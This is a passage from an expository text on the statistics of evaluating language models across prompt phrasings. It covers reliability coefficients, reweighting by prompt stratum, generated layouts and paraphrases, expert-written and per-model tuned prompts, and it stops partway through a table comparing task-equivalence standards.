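This coefficient is the share of the variance in the models' averages that comes from lasting differences between them. A value of 1 means another draw of prompts would rank the models the same way. A prompt's general difficulty doesn't appear in the coefficient, because it shifts all the models' scores equally. Difficulty does matter for a claim about one model's absolute score, so the coefficient for such claims, Φ, adds σ_i²/n to the denominator.

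Suppose the variances are 16 for models, 9 for prompts and 16 for their interaction, in squared percentage points. With one prompt, the reliability of the ranking is 16/32, or 0.50, and Φ is 0.39. With four prompts they rise to 0.80 and 0.72, and with sixteen to 0.94 and 0.91. An evaluator can estimate these variances from a small pilot and then decide how many prompts the real test needs.

All of this holds only for the stated universe of prompts. A reliability of 0.94 over generated templates means that other templates from the same generator would rank the models in nearly the same way, but the ranking could still differ on casual requests.

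### Can three prompts be a sample?

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, applied the theory to language models. They had 16 models rate the teaching in transcripts of mathematics lessons from American primary schools on several dimensions of a rubric, such as how well the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes. They gave each model three kinds of prompt: a basic instruction, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that added details from the rubric. They defined error as the squared difference between the model's standardized rating and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned. They then divided the variance of this error among transcripts, rubric dimensions, models, prompts and their combinations.

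Prompts on their own accounted for a median of 2% of the variance, and models for 7%. The combination of model, prompt and lesson transcript accounted for another 14%. So changing the prompt did alter individual ratings, but the effect depended on which model was rating which transcript.

Unusually, the reliability coefficient in this study describes how consistently particular lessons and rubric dimensions produce large errors when averaged over models and prompts. With 16 models and three prompts it was 0.66. (The absolute version was 0.73, but Hardy and Kim computed it for a broader object, so the two figures aren't comparable.) Putting their rounded medians into the formula gives about 0.63 for three prompts, roughly 0.46 for one and 0.72 for ten. A high value would mean that the models are wrong in the same places every time, so high reliability here doesn't imply accurate measurement.

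Researchers wrote the three kinds of prompt for an earlier study, but these calculations treat them as if they had been drawn from a universe of commonly used strategies. In defence of this assumption, researchers use these strategies widely, and a hand-picked set can stand in for a sample if there is no reason to expect the omitted strategies to behave differently. Hardy and Kim go further and argue that a prompt is unlikely to reduce the error greatly unless it works by a new mechanism outside this universe.

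The evidence for that is thin, as their own intervals show:

| Source of variation | Number tested | Median share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 16 | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Rubric dimensions | 4 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.62 |
| Prompts | 3 | 0.02 | 0 to 0.58 |

Hardy and Kim read the long upper tail for prompts as a sign of brittleness, meaning that a prompt can occasionally add a large error. But the four rubric dimensions have an equally long tail and the 16 models do not, which suggests that much of the tail's length comes from having so few prompts. Even three random draws from a normal distribution leave its variance very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about a quarter of the estimate to nearly 40 times the estimate.

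More prompts of the same kind would narrow the interval, but the universe would still consist of formal instructions written by researchers, with nothing like a head teacher's hurried request for an opinion on a lesson. Hardy and Kim acknowledge that their estimates are conditional on the prompts they included and that a wider universe could change them. Three hand-picked prompts can show that wording matters and give a rough idea of how much, but they cannot support a margin of error for prompts in general.

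### Reweighting results from another population

An evaluator who has tested the right kinds of prompt in the wrong proportions can correct the mean afterwards. Weighting each result from stratum k by p(k)/q(k) gives every stratum its share in p, so results collected under q can estimate the mean under p. The weight is below one for prompts that the test file over-represents and above one for those it under-represents.

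Suppose the file has 100 templates, 100 expert instructions and 100 casual requests, and the evaluator wants the mean for the chat product from the earlier example, where these kinds have shares of 5%, 10% and 85%. The weights are the ratios from that example, 0.15, 0.30 and 2.55. The weighted mean now has the right target, but it relies heavily on the 100 casual requests and is noisier than a plain mean of 300 results. Survey statisticians express the loss as an *effective sample size*, a formula associated with Leslie Kish:

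$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{300^2}{100\,(0.15^2+0.30^2+2.55^2)}=\frac{90{,}000}{661.5}\approx 136.$$

If individual results vary about equally in every stratum, the weighted mean is as precise as a plain mean of 136 prompts drawn directly from p. In the worst case, where each answer is as likely to be right as wrong, its standard error is 4.3 points, compared with 2.9 points for a plain mean of 300 prompts drawn from p.

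The formula also shows where more testing would help. Another 900 templates would raise the effective sample size by less than one, while another 100 casual requests would raise it to about 268. An evaluator who cared only about this product and knew the shares beforehand should have tested 15 templates, 30 expert instructions and 255 casual requests, which would have made every weight equal to one. Testing the same number of prompts from each stratum makes more sense for an evaluator who wants a usable score for every stratum or expects different readers to apply different weights.

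Reweighting corrects each stratum's share of the average, but it doesn't correct for unrepresentative prompts within a stratum. If the 100 casual requests are one template with 100 different questions inserted, they contain only one casual phrasing, and Clark's problem applies again within the stratum that carries 85% of the weight. If researchers wrote the requests to imitate real users and got the style wrong, the weight of 2.55 magnifies the mistake.

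The method fails when a common kind of request was never tested. Suppose casual requests make up 85% of all requests, but the file contains only 150 templates and 150 expert instructions. Suppose also that the model scores 86% on those two kinds after the evaluator weights them in the right proportion. Its score over all requests could be anywhere from 13%, if it fails every casual request, to 98%, if it answers them all correctly. Testing more templates and expert instructions would not narrow that range.

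If an evaluator has no casual requests in the file and rescales the other weights to sum to one, the effective sample size does not show that anything is missing. It comes out at 270 of 300, twice the figure for the file that covered every stratum. With three casual requests in the file, it would have been about four. The 270 is correct for a mean over templates and expert instructions, which together make up 15% of what the product's users send.

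## Equal weights over generated templates and paraphrases

An evaluator can generate hundreds of phrasings of a prompt by using a program to vary its layout or a language model to paraphrase its instruction. The evaluator then usually weights every phrasing equally, so the way the phrasings were generated determines which population of prompts the average describes.

### A grammar of layouts

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built a tool called FormatSpread, which changes only the layout of a prompt. It generates layouts in four steps:

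1. Split the task's original template into fields. A field has a descriptor such as "Question", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text.
2. List the permitted values for each part. Descriptors can keep their original form or appear in title case, capitals or small letters. There are similar menus for separators and for the gaps between fields. For lists of answer options, six ways of bracketing a label combine with six numbering styles.
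3. Draw values at random, subject to rules that exclude unnatural combinations, such as a line break after each descriptor in a template that otherwise runs on one line.
4. Place the instruction first, then one or more worked examples and the item, all in the new layout. The instruction keeps its wording, except that it refers to the options by their new labels.

The bare template for the planet question could come out like this:

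> QUESTION:: Which planet has the shortest year? , OPTIONS:: i) Venus , ii) Mercury , iii) Mars , iv) Earth , ANSWER::

Sclar and colleagues wrote this grammar by hand, using values typical of the formats people write. They checked that it could reproduce the layouts of more than 100 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. So the grammar covers many layouts people have used, but it contains no information about how often people use each one.

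A uniform average over these layouts estimates the model's expected score when someone draws the layout at random from the menus and keeps the instruction and worked examples fixed. This population contains only benchmark templates. It excludes the casual message about settling a bet, which no combination of separators and capitals would produce.

FormatSpread reports the *spread*, the accuracy under the best layout minus the accuracy under the worst. To find these two layouts with fewer tests, it keeps a running estimate of each layout's accuracy and mostly tests the layouts most likely to be the best, then those most likely to be the worst. Pooling all the answers from this search therefore doesn't give the uniform average, because far too many of them come from extreme layouts.

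Sclar and colleagues tested several models from 2023 on 53 tasks, with ten random layouts per task. They found a median spread of 7.5 points, and more than 70 points on a few tasks. Some of this spread is probably the marking artefact that Hua and colleagues found later, because the scores came from option probabilities. The spread can also only grow as layouts are added. Sclar and colleagues expected it to grow by at least five points between 10 and 20 layouts for about 17% of tasks.

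### Paraphrases from a language model

Mizrahi and colleagues varied the instruction instead. They started from the original templates of their benchmarks and had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, produce new ones in three ways:

- Rephrasing: the model rewords an original template.
- Description first: in a single call, the model describes the task and then writes various templates for it.
- Gradual generation: one call produces a description of the task, a second produces an instruction with the help of example inputs and outputs, and a third turns the results into a template.

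An annotator then removed templates that were incoherent or did not fit the task. About 90% remained for LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks such as naming a word without a given letter, and 84% for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder tasks.

The uniform average over such a list is the expected score on an instruction drawn at random from those that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote and the annotator kept. Mizrahi and colleagues also tested four OpenAI models on ten LMENTRY tasks, and in 72.5% of cases the original instruction scored higher than the estimated average of the paraphrases. For davinci, the oldest of the four, the advantage averaged 21 points. Perhaps the benchmark's creators had picked clear wordings, or the models had been trained on the originals. Either way, replacing the originals with paraphrases makes the instructions harder, at least for these models.

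Mizrahi and colleagues also found that removing the paraphrases their annotator had marked as faulty hardly changed how the models ranked by average score. The rankings with and without those paraphrases had a Kendall correlation of 0.978 on LMENTRY and 0.983 on BIG-bench Hard, leaving out one task with an apparent scoring error. They concluded that evaluators may not need to check paraphrases by hand. But the faulty paraphrases made up only 10% to 16% of the list, and the test can't show whether the ranking would hold for instructions that GPT-3.5-Turbo would not have written.

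### How the list sets the weights

Suppose a model answers 80% of a test correctly when letters label the options and 60% when numbers do. With one template of each kind, weighted equally, its average is 70%. The evaluator then adds a template with Roman numerals, on which the model also scores 60%. The average falls to (80% + 60% + 60%)/3 ≈ 66.7%, although the model is the same, because the weight of lettered options has dropped from a half to a third.

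More generally, if n templates have an average score of S and the evaluator adds m templates with an average score of S′, the uniform average changes by

$$\frac{m}{n+m}\,(S'-S).$$

In the example this is one third of (0.60 − 0.70), or −0.033. The table shows the same invented model on four equally weighted lists, assuming that capital and small letters both give 0.80 and every kind of numeral gives 0.60.

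| Label styles on the list | Weight of letters | Uniform average |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, numbers | 1/2 | 0.700 |
| Letters, numbers, Roman numerals | 1/3 | 0.667 |
| Capital letters, small letters, numbers | 2/3 | 0.733 |
| The six styles in FormatSpread | 1/3 | 0.667 |

A second model that scored 0.68 with every style would score lower than the first on two of these lists and higher on the other two.

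FormatSpread's six styles are ordinary numbers, capital letters, lowercase letters, capital Roman numerals, lowercase Roman numerals and special characters that look like Roman numerals. If each style is equally likely, half of all lists of options use some kind of Roman numeral. It is hard to believe that half of the people who write multiple-choice prompts do the same. Philosophers of probability know this problem well, since a rule that treats all possibilities equally gives different answers depending on how one divides them up.

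In one of Sclar and colleagues' tasks, the prompt contained ten sentences labelled I to X and two answer options. A reply counted as correct if it began with the expected answer. Changing the option labels from I and II to 1 and 2 raised accuracy from 20.1% to 52.2%. The Roman option labels may have confused the model because "I" referred to both the first sentence and the first option. The grammar treats the two layouts as equivalent, although the Roman one is more ambiguous.

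Paraphrases have hidden weights too. The table shows how much of each of Mizrahi and colleagues' lists came from each method, pooled over tasks. (The small remainder appears to be the original instructions.)

| Method | LMENTRY (2,186 templates) | BIG-bench Hard (2,209 templates) |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 19% | 28% |
| Description first | 56% | 29% |
| Gradual generation | 24% | 42% |

These shares depend on how many templates GPT-3.5-Turbo produced with each method and how many the annotator kept. If a model scored 20 points higher on the description-first templates than on the rest, switching from the LMENTRY shares to the BIG-bench Hard shares would lower its average by more than five points.

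Deleting near-copies from a list of prompts also changes the weights. Polo and colleagues wanted 100 prompts for a language model that judges other models' replies, so they had ChatGPT write 10,000 variants and deleted those that were too similar to one another. If 9,000 of the variants had been close copies of a single wording, that wording would have had 90% of the weight before the deletions and might have had 1% afterwards. Deleting near-copies is sensible if the aim is to cover many wordings, but the remaining list no longer shows which wordings were common, even in ChatGPT's own output.

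### The case for generated lists

Such lists are still useful because other researchers can reproduce the results, the phrasings cost almost nothing, and nobody has to share private messages. A model's answers also should not depend on punctuation or on a choice between synonyms, so the exact choice of variants may seem unimportant.

The claim about reproducibility is largely right. Mizrahi and colleagues published their paraphrases, Polo and colleagues published their MMLU results, and other researchers have since reused both. A grammar with a recorded random seed produces the same layouts every time. If a commercial model writes the paraphrases, the procedure may not be repeatable, because the model's owner can change or withdraw it, but the published list can still be reused. An evaluator can just as easily publish a list of instructions collected from researchers, though, so reproducibility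 doesn't favour generated phrasings in particular.

Generated phrasings are easy to write but can be expensive to run, because the model must answer every item once per phrasing. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated that their full evaluation would cost thousands of dollars on GPT-4, and they excluded commercial models from it partly for that reason. Sclar and colleagues kept the cost down by testing selectively, searching 320 layouts on GPT-3.5 for less than $10 per task on average.

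Generating prompts has a real advantage for privacy because it requires no records of use. This matters most to outside evaluators, who rarely have access to a company's logs, and to anyone testing a model that has no users yet. However, the resulting list contains no evidence about what people send.

The case for equal weights is weakest where it treats the list of phrasings as unimportant because meaningless features of a prompt *should* not matter. If those features don't affect a model, one phrasing is enough, but if they do, the mean depends on the weights, which can't be derived from the principle that the model ought to be indifferent.

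The principle does support testing whether a model's answers depend on layout. An odd layout with Roman numerals is a fair test of the claim that they don't, even if people rarely use it. The evaluator can then report the spread or the worst score, neither of which requires weights. The fact that half of the lists had Roman numerals matters only when the evaluator reports a mean and readers take it as the score to expect in use.

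Some evidence also suggests that no layout is neutral between models. Sclar and colleagues compared three pairs of models and found that when one layout beat another for one model, it also won for the second only 56% to 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The weights on layouts can therefore favour one model over another, so a uniform average may not be fair to both.

### Choosing a summary and taking the pool as given

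As mentioned earlier, Mizrahi and colleagues want the summary to fit its user: the best template for a company with one product, and the average for those who build general models. They advise the company to confirm its choice of template on fresh items. For a platform that offers many tasks, such as a general-purpose chatbot, they propose a combined score,

$$\text{Max}\times\big(1-(\text{Max}-\text{Avg})\big),$$

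which rewards a high best score and penalizes a large drop from the best template to the average one.

The choice of summary can make a large difference. On an LMENTRY task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest score when each model was given its best template, at 0.74, but they averaged only 0.17 and 0.15 over all templates. Falcon's combined score is therefore 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. Either model might suit a developer with a fixed template, but probably not one who expects varied instructions.

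Mizrahi and colleagues change the formula to suit the purpose but keep the same list of prompts, weighted equally. The chatbot's users write their own messages, so its operator cares about the average over those messages, but the combined score averages over paraphrases by GPT-3.5-Turbo. If the purpose should determine whether to use a maximum or a mean, it should also determine which prompts go into the mean.

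Polo and colleagues address the cost of running long lists with a method called PromptEval. It estimates the score of every template from a small part of the score table, as follows:

1. Choose some cells of the table so that each template and each item gets roughly the same number of tests, and record whether the model was right.
2. Fit a statistical model in which template i has an ease θ_i and item j has a difficulty β_j. The probability of a correct answer is

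$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

3. Fill in the untested cells with these probabilities and average each row to estimate that template's score.
4. Count each template once and calculate the distribution of the scores.

For example, a template with an ease of 1 has a 73% chance of success on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. In the more accurate versions, the fitted model also uses features of a template's text, so results for one template help to predict results for similar ones. On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution over 100 templates with about as many tests as two ordinary single-template evaluations, although the extremes of the distribution took more tests to estimate than the middle.

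The method takes the pool of I templates as given and weights each one by 1/I. Polo and colleagues list the choice of prompts as an unanswered question and call it the key challenge once evaluators stop relying on a single prompt. They also suggest that each prompt matters less when there are many. That is true of single templates, since one in a hundred can't move the mean by more than a point. But having many templates doesn't help if a whole kind of prompt is missing or one kind fills half the list.

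The pool of templates also determines what the quantiles mean. Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95% quantile, the score that only the best 5% of templates exceed, as what an expert prompt engineer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user who knows nothing about prompting would experience. But they generated their MMLU templates with the approach of Sclar and colleagues, and the worst of those templates present a complete, orderly question with punctuation that happens to lower the score. A beginner is more likely to leave something out or ask the question in passing, and no template in the pool does either. A low quantile is useful for showing how much an unlucky layout can hurt the score, but evidence about beginners has to come from prompts that beginners write.

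### A span of 74.7 points

Thakur and colleagues varied the wording of the questions themselves and report that accuracy under different phrasings spans 74.7 percentage points on average. They tested eight open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems each from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics). One language model generated rewordings, and a second discarded any that changed the correct answer, leaving an average of 20.2 per problem. A third graded the replies.

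The rewordings came from 32 transformations in four groups:

- Linguistic changes, such as a more polite tone or the passive voice.
- Referential changes, which replace the names of things in the problem.
- Pragmatic changes, which recast the problem for an occupation such as chef or farmer.
- Structural changes, which range from extra whitespace to a version that looks like computer code.

The figure of 74.7 points is the difference between best-case and worst-case accuracy, averaged over 24 pairs of model and benchmark. Thakur and colleagues counted a problem as correct in the best case if the model solved *at least one* version of it, and in the worst case only if the model solved *every* version. This difference is not the gap between a good phrasing and a bad one, because the versions a model fails can vary from problem to problem. Phi-4, for instance, scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K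 problems, with a best case of 99.2% and a worst case of 38.2%. A single way of wording all the problems might not lower its score to 38.2%. A user would get that score only by happening to use a wording the model fails for every problem that has one.

This measure can be large even when no phrasing is harder than another. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving any version of any problem, independently of the other versions. Every phrasing has an expected score of 90%, so the choice of weights doesn't change the expected mean. With the original and 20 rewordings, the model has an 11% chance (0.9 to the power of 21) of solving all 21 versions and will almost certainly solve at least one, so the span is 89 points. With only five rewordings it would be 47 points. Real successes are not independent, but the span still grows as rewordings are added. Using one random rewording per problem,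 Thakur and colleagues found 30% of the problems whose marks changed somewhere in the full set. They found 74% with five rewordings and 93% with ten.

The span also depends on which models generate, check and mark the rewordings. It equals the share of problems that rewording can break plus the share it can rescue. These shares averaged 45.9% and 28.8% in the main experiment, giving a span of about 75 points. When Qwen3-30B did all three jobs, they were 34.0% and 25.9%, giving a span of about 60 points. The order of the models by fragility hardly changed, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the span. Thakur and colleagues did not check any of the judgements against human ones, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

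The calculation does not account for how often people use a wording. The best and worst cases are unweighted, so a single strange rewording counts as much against a model as a very common one. The number of rewordings of each kind depends on the problem's text. A program ranks the four groups by how well their requirements match the problem, for example whether it contains names that can be replaced, and divides the rewordings among them in the ratio 1.0 to 0.75 to 0.55 to 0.40.

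The results for single transformations are more useful to someone who wants a mean. Across all models and benchmarks, adding extra whitespace made 11.7% of previously correct answers wrong, while turning a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% wrong. The transformations ranked similarly by harm across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Changing the weights would therefore tend to move all the models' means in the same direction, even if by different amounts.

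The version that looks like code made 41.2% of correct answers wrong and 21.6% of wrong answers correct. At those rates, a model that solves 80% of the original problems would solve about 51% of them in code form. How much this lowers its expected score in use depends on how often people write this way. If one request in a hundred looks like code and the rest look like the original problems, the expected score falls by 0.3 points. If half of them look like code, as might happen in a tool for programmers, it falls by more than 14 points.

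## Instructions written or tuned by experts

A generated list leaves out the judgement that a skilled person puts into a prompt. An evaluator who wants to include it can turn to experts, but "expert-written" can describe three different populations:

- The benchmark author's own prompt: whoever built the test wrote one instruction, which has a weight of one for every model.
- A set from several specialists: each of them writes an instruction for the same task, and every model answers under all of them, usually with equal weights.
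- A tuned prompt for each model: someone revises the instruction until a particular model does well with it, so each model has its own prompt with a weight of one.

The author's prompt and the specialists' set are *common* populations, because every model faces the same prompts. Tuning produces *per-model* populations.

Some benchmark designers deliberately keep their prompts plain. HELM's creators wanted developers to build models that work without "model-specific incantations", as *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) notes. That aim is reasonable, but a single plain prompt is a weak test of whether a model meets it.

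### First drafts from specialists

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, collected 319 instructions from 36 graduate students in language processing, all with some experience of the models and tasks. For each task, they asked 12 of the students to write one instruction. The tasks came from MMLU, which they treated as a single task, and from BIG-bench Lite, a small selection from BIG-bench. They asked the students to write the instructions they thought would "perform the best" on a list of ten models and model families. The students had about 30 minutes for 10 to 15 assignments, or two to three minutes each, so the instructions are experts' first drafts.

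The models had learned to follow instructions by training on published collections of tasks, each with written instructions. Sun and colleagues could therefore compare a model's accuracy under instructions from its training data with its accuracy under the students' instructions, which it had never seen.

| Model | Training instructions | Students' instructions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 57.3% | 54.2% | −3.1 |
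| Flan-T5-11B | 61.4% | 59.2% | −2.2 |
| T0++ (11B) | 52.6% | 49.8% | −2.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | 44.1% | 38.5% | −5.6 |
| Alpaca-13B | 49.1% | 43.9% | −5.2 |

Sun and colleagues put the average drop at more than five points, but these five differences average 3.8. The size of the drop also depends on how the tasks are weighted. The scores in the table give MMLU a quarter of the weight and three groups of BIG-bench Lite tasks the rest. No model lost more than 2.2 points on MMLU, while Alpaca-7B's accuracy on tasks with several categories fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. If each of MMLU's 57 subjects counted as much as each of the 14 other tasks, every drop in the table would be smaller.

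In a further test on seven BIG-bench datasets, the largest Flan-T5 did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct instruction it had not seen. A benchmark whose prompts resemble the training data can therefore overstate how well a model follows other people's instructions.

These results are dated. The models are small and date from 2023 or earlier, and the researchers scored them by the probabilities of the answer options, the method that Hua and colleagues later found to exaggerate differences between templates. Developers of leading models rarely publish their training instructions, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on those models.

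A more recent study found that specialists can write worse prompts than language models do. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, asked 15 people and 15 language models to write prompts for judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query. Each person had at least a master's degree in computer science, had worked with language models, and had published at a conference on information retrieval. After unusable prompts were discarded, 12 from people and 12 from models remained for each of three versions of the task. The researchers ran these prompts on three models and measured the models' agreement with official human judgements.

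When GPT-4o had to choose the more relevant of two passages, it agreed with the human judgements 58% of the time under the specialists' prompts and 85% under the model-written ones. When it rated passages from 0 to 3, the two sets did equally well on average. The specialists' results for pairs of passages also had a standard deviation of 37 points around the 58% mean, so at least one prompt must have scored below 30%. A specialist who had tried that prompt on a few examples would presumably have rewritten it.

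Prompts tested this way may behave differently. For the 0-to-3 ratings, Arabzadeh and Clarke also ran UMBRELA, an open reproduction of the prompt behind Microsoft Bing's relevance assessor. It did consistently well on all three models, while none of the newly collected prompts was consistently the best.

### The argument for tuning before testing

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, argue that an evaluator should tune the prompt for each model before comparing models. Their argument has five steps:

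1. A company evaluates models to find out which will do best in its application.
2. Before deploying a model, the company tunes the prompt for that model.
3. The application will therefore run on the tuned prompt, so the score under that prompt is the relevant one.
4. Tuning helps some models more than others, so the best model under a common prompt may not be the best after tuning.
5. The company should therefore tune the prompt for each candidate first and compare the tuned scores.

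The paper describes tuning as common industry practice but gives no figures on how many developers do it. Its experiment tests the claim that tuning changes the ranking.

Sadjoli and colleagues tested five models released in 2024, whose names they withhold for confidentiality, on eight datasets. Three datasets are public (GSM8K, OpenbookQA and part of MMLU), and five come from business software and cover tasks such as answering questions about product documentation. In the main experiment, GPT-4o proposed up to 24 revisions of the instruction for each model and dataset. A program kept a revision only if it raised the model's score on a validation set of at most 100 examples. The table gives the scores on two of the datasets.

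| Model | GSM8K, common prompt | GSM8K, tuned | Delivery notes, common prompt | Delivery notes, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83.3 | 82.0 | 59.9 | 60.7 |
| B | 85.0 | 89.7 | 24.6 | 73.1 |
| C | 80.7 | 85.7 | 69.2 | 69.3 |
| D | 81.3 | 93.0 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| E | 81.3 | 88.7 | 66.2 | 66.4 |

On GSM8K, model D moved from a tie for third place to first. On the delivery notes, a data extraction task, model B rose from last place to second, while the other four models kept their order. Over all eight datasets, the Kendall correlation between the rankings before and after tuning averaged 0.23. Five models form ten pairs, so on average about six pairs kept their order and four swapped.

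There is good evidence that tuning can change a ranking, but the average correlation probably overstates how often it does, because many of the models were nearly tied to begin with. On GSM8K, the five models' scores with the common prompt are within 4.4 points of each other on a test of 300 problems, so a different sample of problems could also have reordered them. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimization only once, so they can't separate the effect of tuning from luck in the search. They used all 56 examples in one dataset as the test set, so the examples used for tuning must have come from the test set. Their detailed results for MMLU repeat the GSM8K figures in every column but one, so that part of the ranking can't be checked.

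Some of the gain also came from how replies were scored. In one GSM8K example, model D correctly calculated that Tom had 91 trees left, but ended its reply with "after 10 years". The scoring program took the last number, 10, as the answer. The tuned prompt included an instruction to put the final answer prominently at the end, which fixed the score without improving the arithmetic. But format can also matter in practical use. On the delivery notes, model B had been returning empty values, which a company that feeds the output into a database can't use.

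A better prompt shared by all models may raise scores almost as much as tuning a prompt for each model. Aali and colleagues tested six models on seven HELM benchmarks under five kinds of prompt, and averaged the results over models and benchmarks. HELM's standard prompt scored 60.5%. The same instruction in a more structured layout scored 61.4%, and adding a request to reason step by step raised this to 66.2%. Two automatic optimizers, which search for good worked examples or instructions for each model, reached 66.3%.

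Asking for step-by-step reasoning also changed the comparison between models. On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% under HELM's prompt. When both models were asked to reason step by step, they nearly tied, with Claude at 35.3% and o3 Mini at 34.2%. o3 Mini already reasons before it answers, so it had little to gain. Most leading models now do the same, so the difference between a plain prompt and a good one may be smaller for them than in these experiments.

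Tuning can also lower accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.7% with HELM's prompt but 56.5% with a prompt from one optimizer. Only 35 validation questions were available for choosing that prompt, so a poor one could have scored best on them by chance.

### One instruction run a million times, and a chatbot

Suppose a logistics company writes one instruction for extracting data from delivery notes and runs it on a million notes. The prompt population then has a single phrasing, which the company controls and has good reason to improve. All five steps of the argument hold in this case, and an average over other people's phrasings would be irrelevant to the company.

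The highest-scoring option may still not be the best choice, because the company pays for every word the model reads. In Aali and colleagues' experiment, even the most expensive optimization run cost less than $10, but the optimized prompts added about 1,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) to each request. The request for step-by-step reasoning, with its layout, added 164. Over a million notes, the optimized prompts would add over 1.6 billion more tokens than that request, for an average gain of 0.1 points.

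Now take a chatbot whose users write their own messages. The argument breaks down at the claim that the application will run on the tuned prompt. The operator can tune the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, but nobody tunes the messages. If h(m) is the system prompt tuned for model m, u is a user's message, and p(u) is the weight of that message, the relevant score is

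$$\theta_m=\sum_u p(u)\,s_m\big(h(m),u\big).$$

The system prompt may differ between models, while the weights on users' messages stay the same. If the operator tunes the whole prompt on tidy benchmark questions, the score applies to a service in which an engineer rewrites every user's request. The tuned system prompt might still help with real messages, but the operator has to test it on them to find out.

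### What a comparison of tuned models compares

With per-model tuning, two models no longer answer the same prompts, and the difference between their scores mixes two effects. Here are invented scores for two models on the same items, under a prompt tuned for each:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for A | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Tuned for B | 0.80 | 0.88 |

When each model uses its own prompt, A leads by 0.02, which is its 0.12 lead on the prompt tuned for A minus the 0.10 that B gains by switching to its own prompt. On the prompt tuned for B, B leads by 0.08. A comparison of tuned models therefore ranks pairs of a model and a prompt, and A's narrow lead doesn't mean it would do better on every prompt the two models share. Sadjoli and colleagues did not test whether a prompt tuned for one model also helps the others, so their results can't show how much of each gain needed separate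 prompts.

Comparing models on tuned instructions is fair if the claim is about finished applications and each model gets the same opportunity to improve. For every model, tuning should start from the same instruction, use the same examples and a similar number of attempts, and be followed by a test on items not used in tuning. The tuning should also resemble what the reader of the score would do. A small firm that tries three wordings won't learn much from scores that an optimizer reached after thousands of trials.

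A developer who tries more prompts can report a higher score even when none of those prompts is better. Suppose 16 prompts are equally good, each with an 85% chance of success on any item. If a developer tries all 16 on 100 items and reports the best score, that score will be about 91% on average, while a rival who tried one prompt will report about 85%. Testing the chosen prompt on fresh items removes this false lead, but a developer who searched longer and found a better prompt will still have a real advantage, so a leaderboard also has to limit or report the search. Aali and colleagues warn that tuning could otherwise encourage developers to game leaderboards.

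Some public benchmarks already vary the prompt by model. MTEB tests embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare them. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) documents that MTEB's default prompts vary by model as well as by task. The resulting scores can guide someone who will use each model with its default prompt, but they are poor evidence about which model works better with instructions users write themselves.

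### Whom a handful of specialists represents

A common set of specialists' prompts avoids this problem, but the specialists are usually a convenience sample of people the researchers could easily reach. Sun and colleagues' writers were all graduate students in one field, and most of Arabzadeh and Clarke's came from three academic laboratories. These writers may share prompting habits that other people don't have. Flan-T5-11B's scores on the question-answering tasks in BIG-bench Lite had a standard deviation of 8.5 points across the students' instructions. For ten instructions, the standard error would be 2.7 points if they were a random sample from the population in the claim, but they were not.

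The specialists may still be representative of the people who write system prompts, since those people also tend to have technical training, know something about the model, and write instructions for repeated use.

The reply is plausible for first drafts but weaker for finished products. Someone who maintains a system prompt can revise it for months as failures appear, whereas Sun and colleagues' students had a few minutes for each task. A prompt that scores below 30% is unlikely to last long in a paid product, though it can remain in a research collection. Testing a model on specialists' first drafts therefore probably understates how well it does under deployed system prompts. Those drafts are also no substitute for the prompts of other groups, such as beginning programmers.

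An evaluator can check whether the researchers' prompts resemble companies' prompts by collecting system prompts from a few companies in different industries and running both sets on the same items. If each model scores about the same with both sets, the researchers' convenience sample is much easier to defend. If the scores differ, the evaluator should use the companies' prompts for claims about deployed products.

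## When two prompts count as the same task

Comparing two sets of prompts on the same items is fair only if both sets pose the same tasks. The three versions of the planet question clearly do, since all of them include the same four planets. But real requests often leave out something that is in the benchmark prompt, and then it is less obvious whether the two prompts are phrasings of one item or two different items.

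### Three standards and one bug

Suppose a function called `average` crashes when it receives an empty list. One user files a complete report:

> `average([])` stops with a ZeroDivisionError. It should return 0. To reproduce this, start Python 3.12, import the module and call `average([])`.

Another user types:

> this crashes on empty input, fix it

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, give a request like the second as an example and consider the underlying task identical to that of a detailed report. Whether they are right depends on which of three standards we apply:

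- Same meaning: going only by the words, the same replies would satisfy both prompts.
- Same information content: both prompts state the same facts and requirements, in whatever wording, order or tone.
- Same intention: the people who wrote the prompts want the same result, whether or not they wrote it down.

The short request differs from the report in meaning. A programmer who makes the function return 0 satisfies both, but one who makes it display "please enter at least one number" satisfies only the short request. The short request also contains less information, because it omits the error, the expected result and the steps. The intention is the same if the second user also wants 0, but a reader can't tell that from the message. The table adds two more versions to show how the standards can give different answers.

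| Compared with the complete report | Same meaning | Same information | Same intention |
|---|---|---|---|
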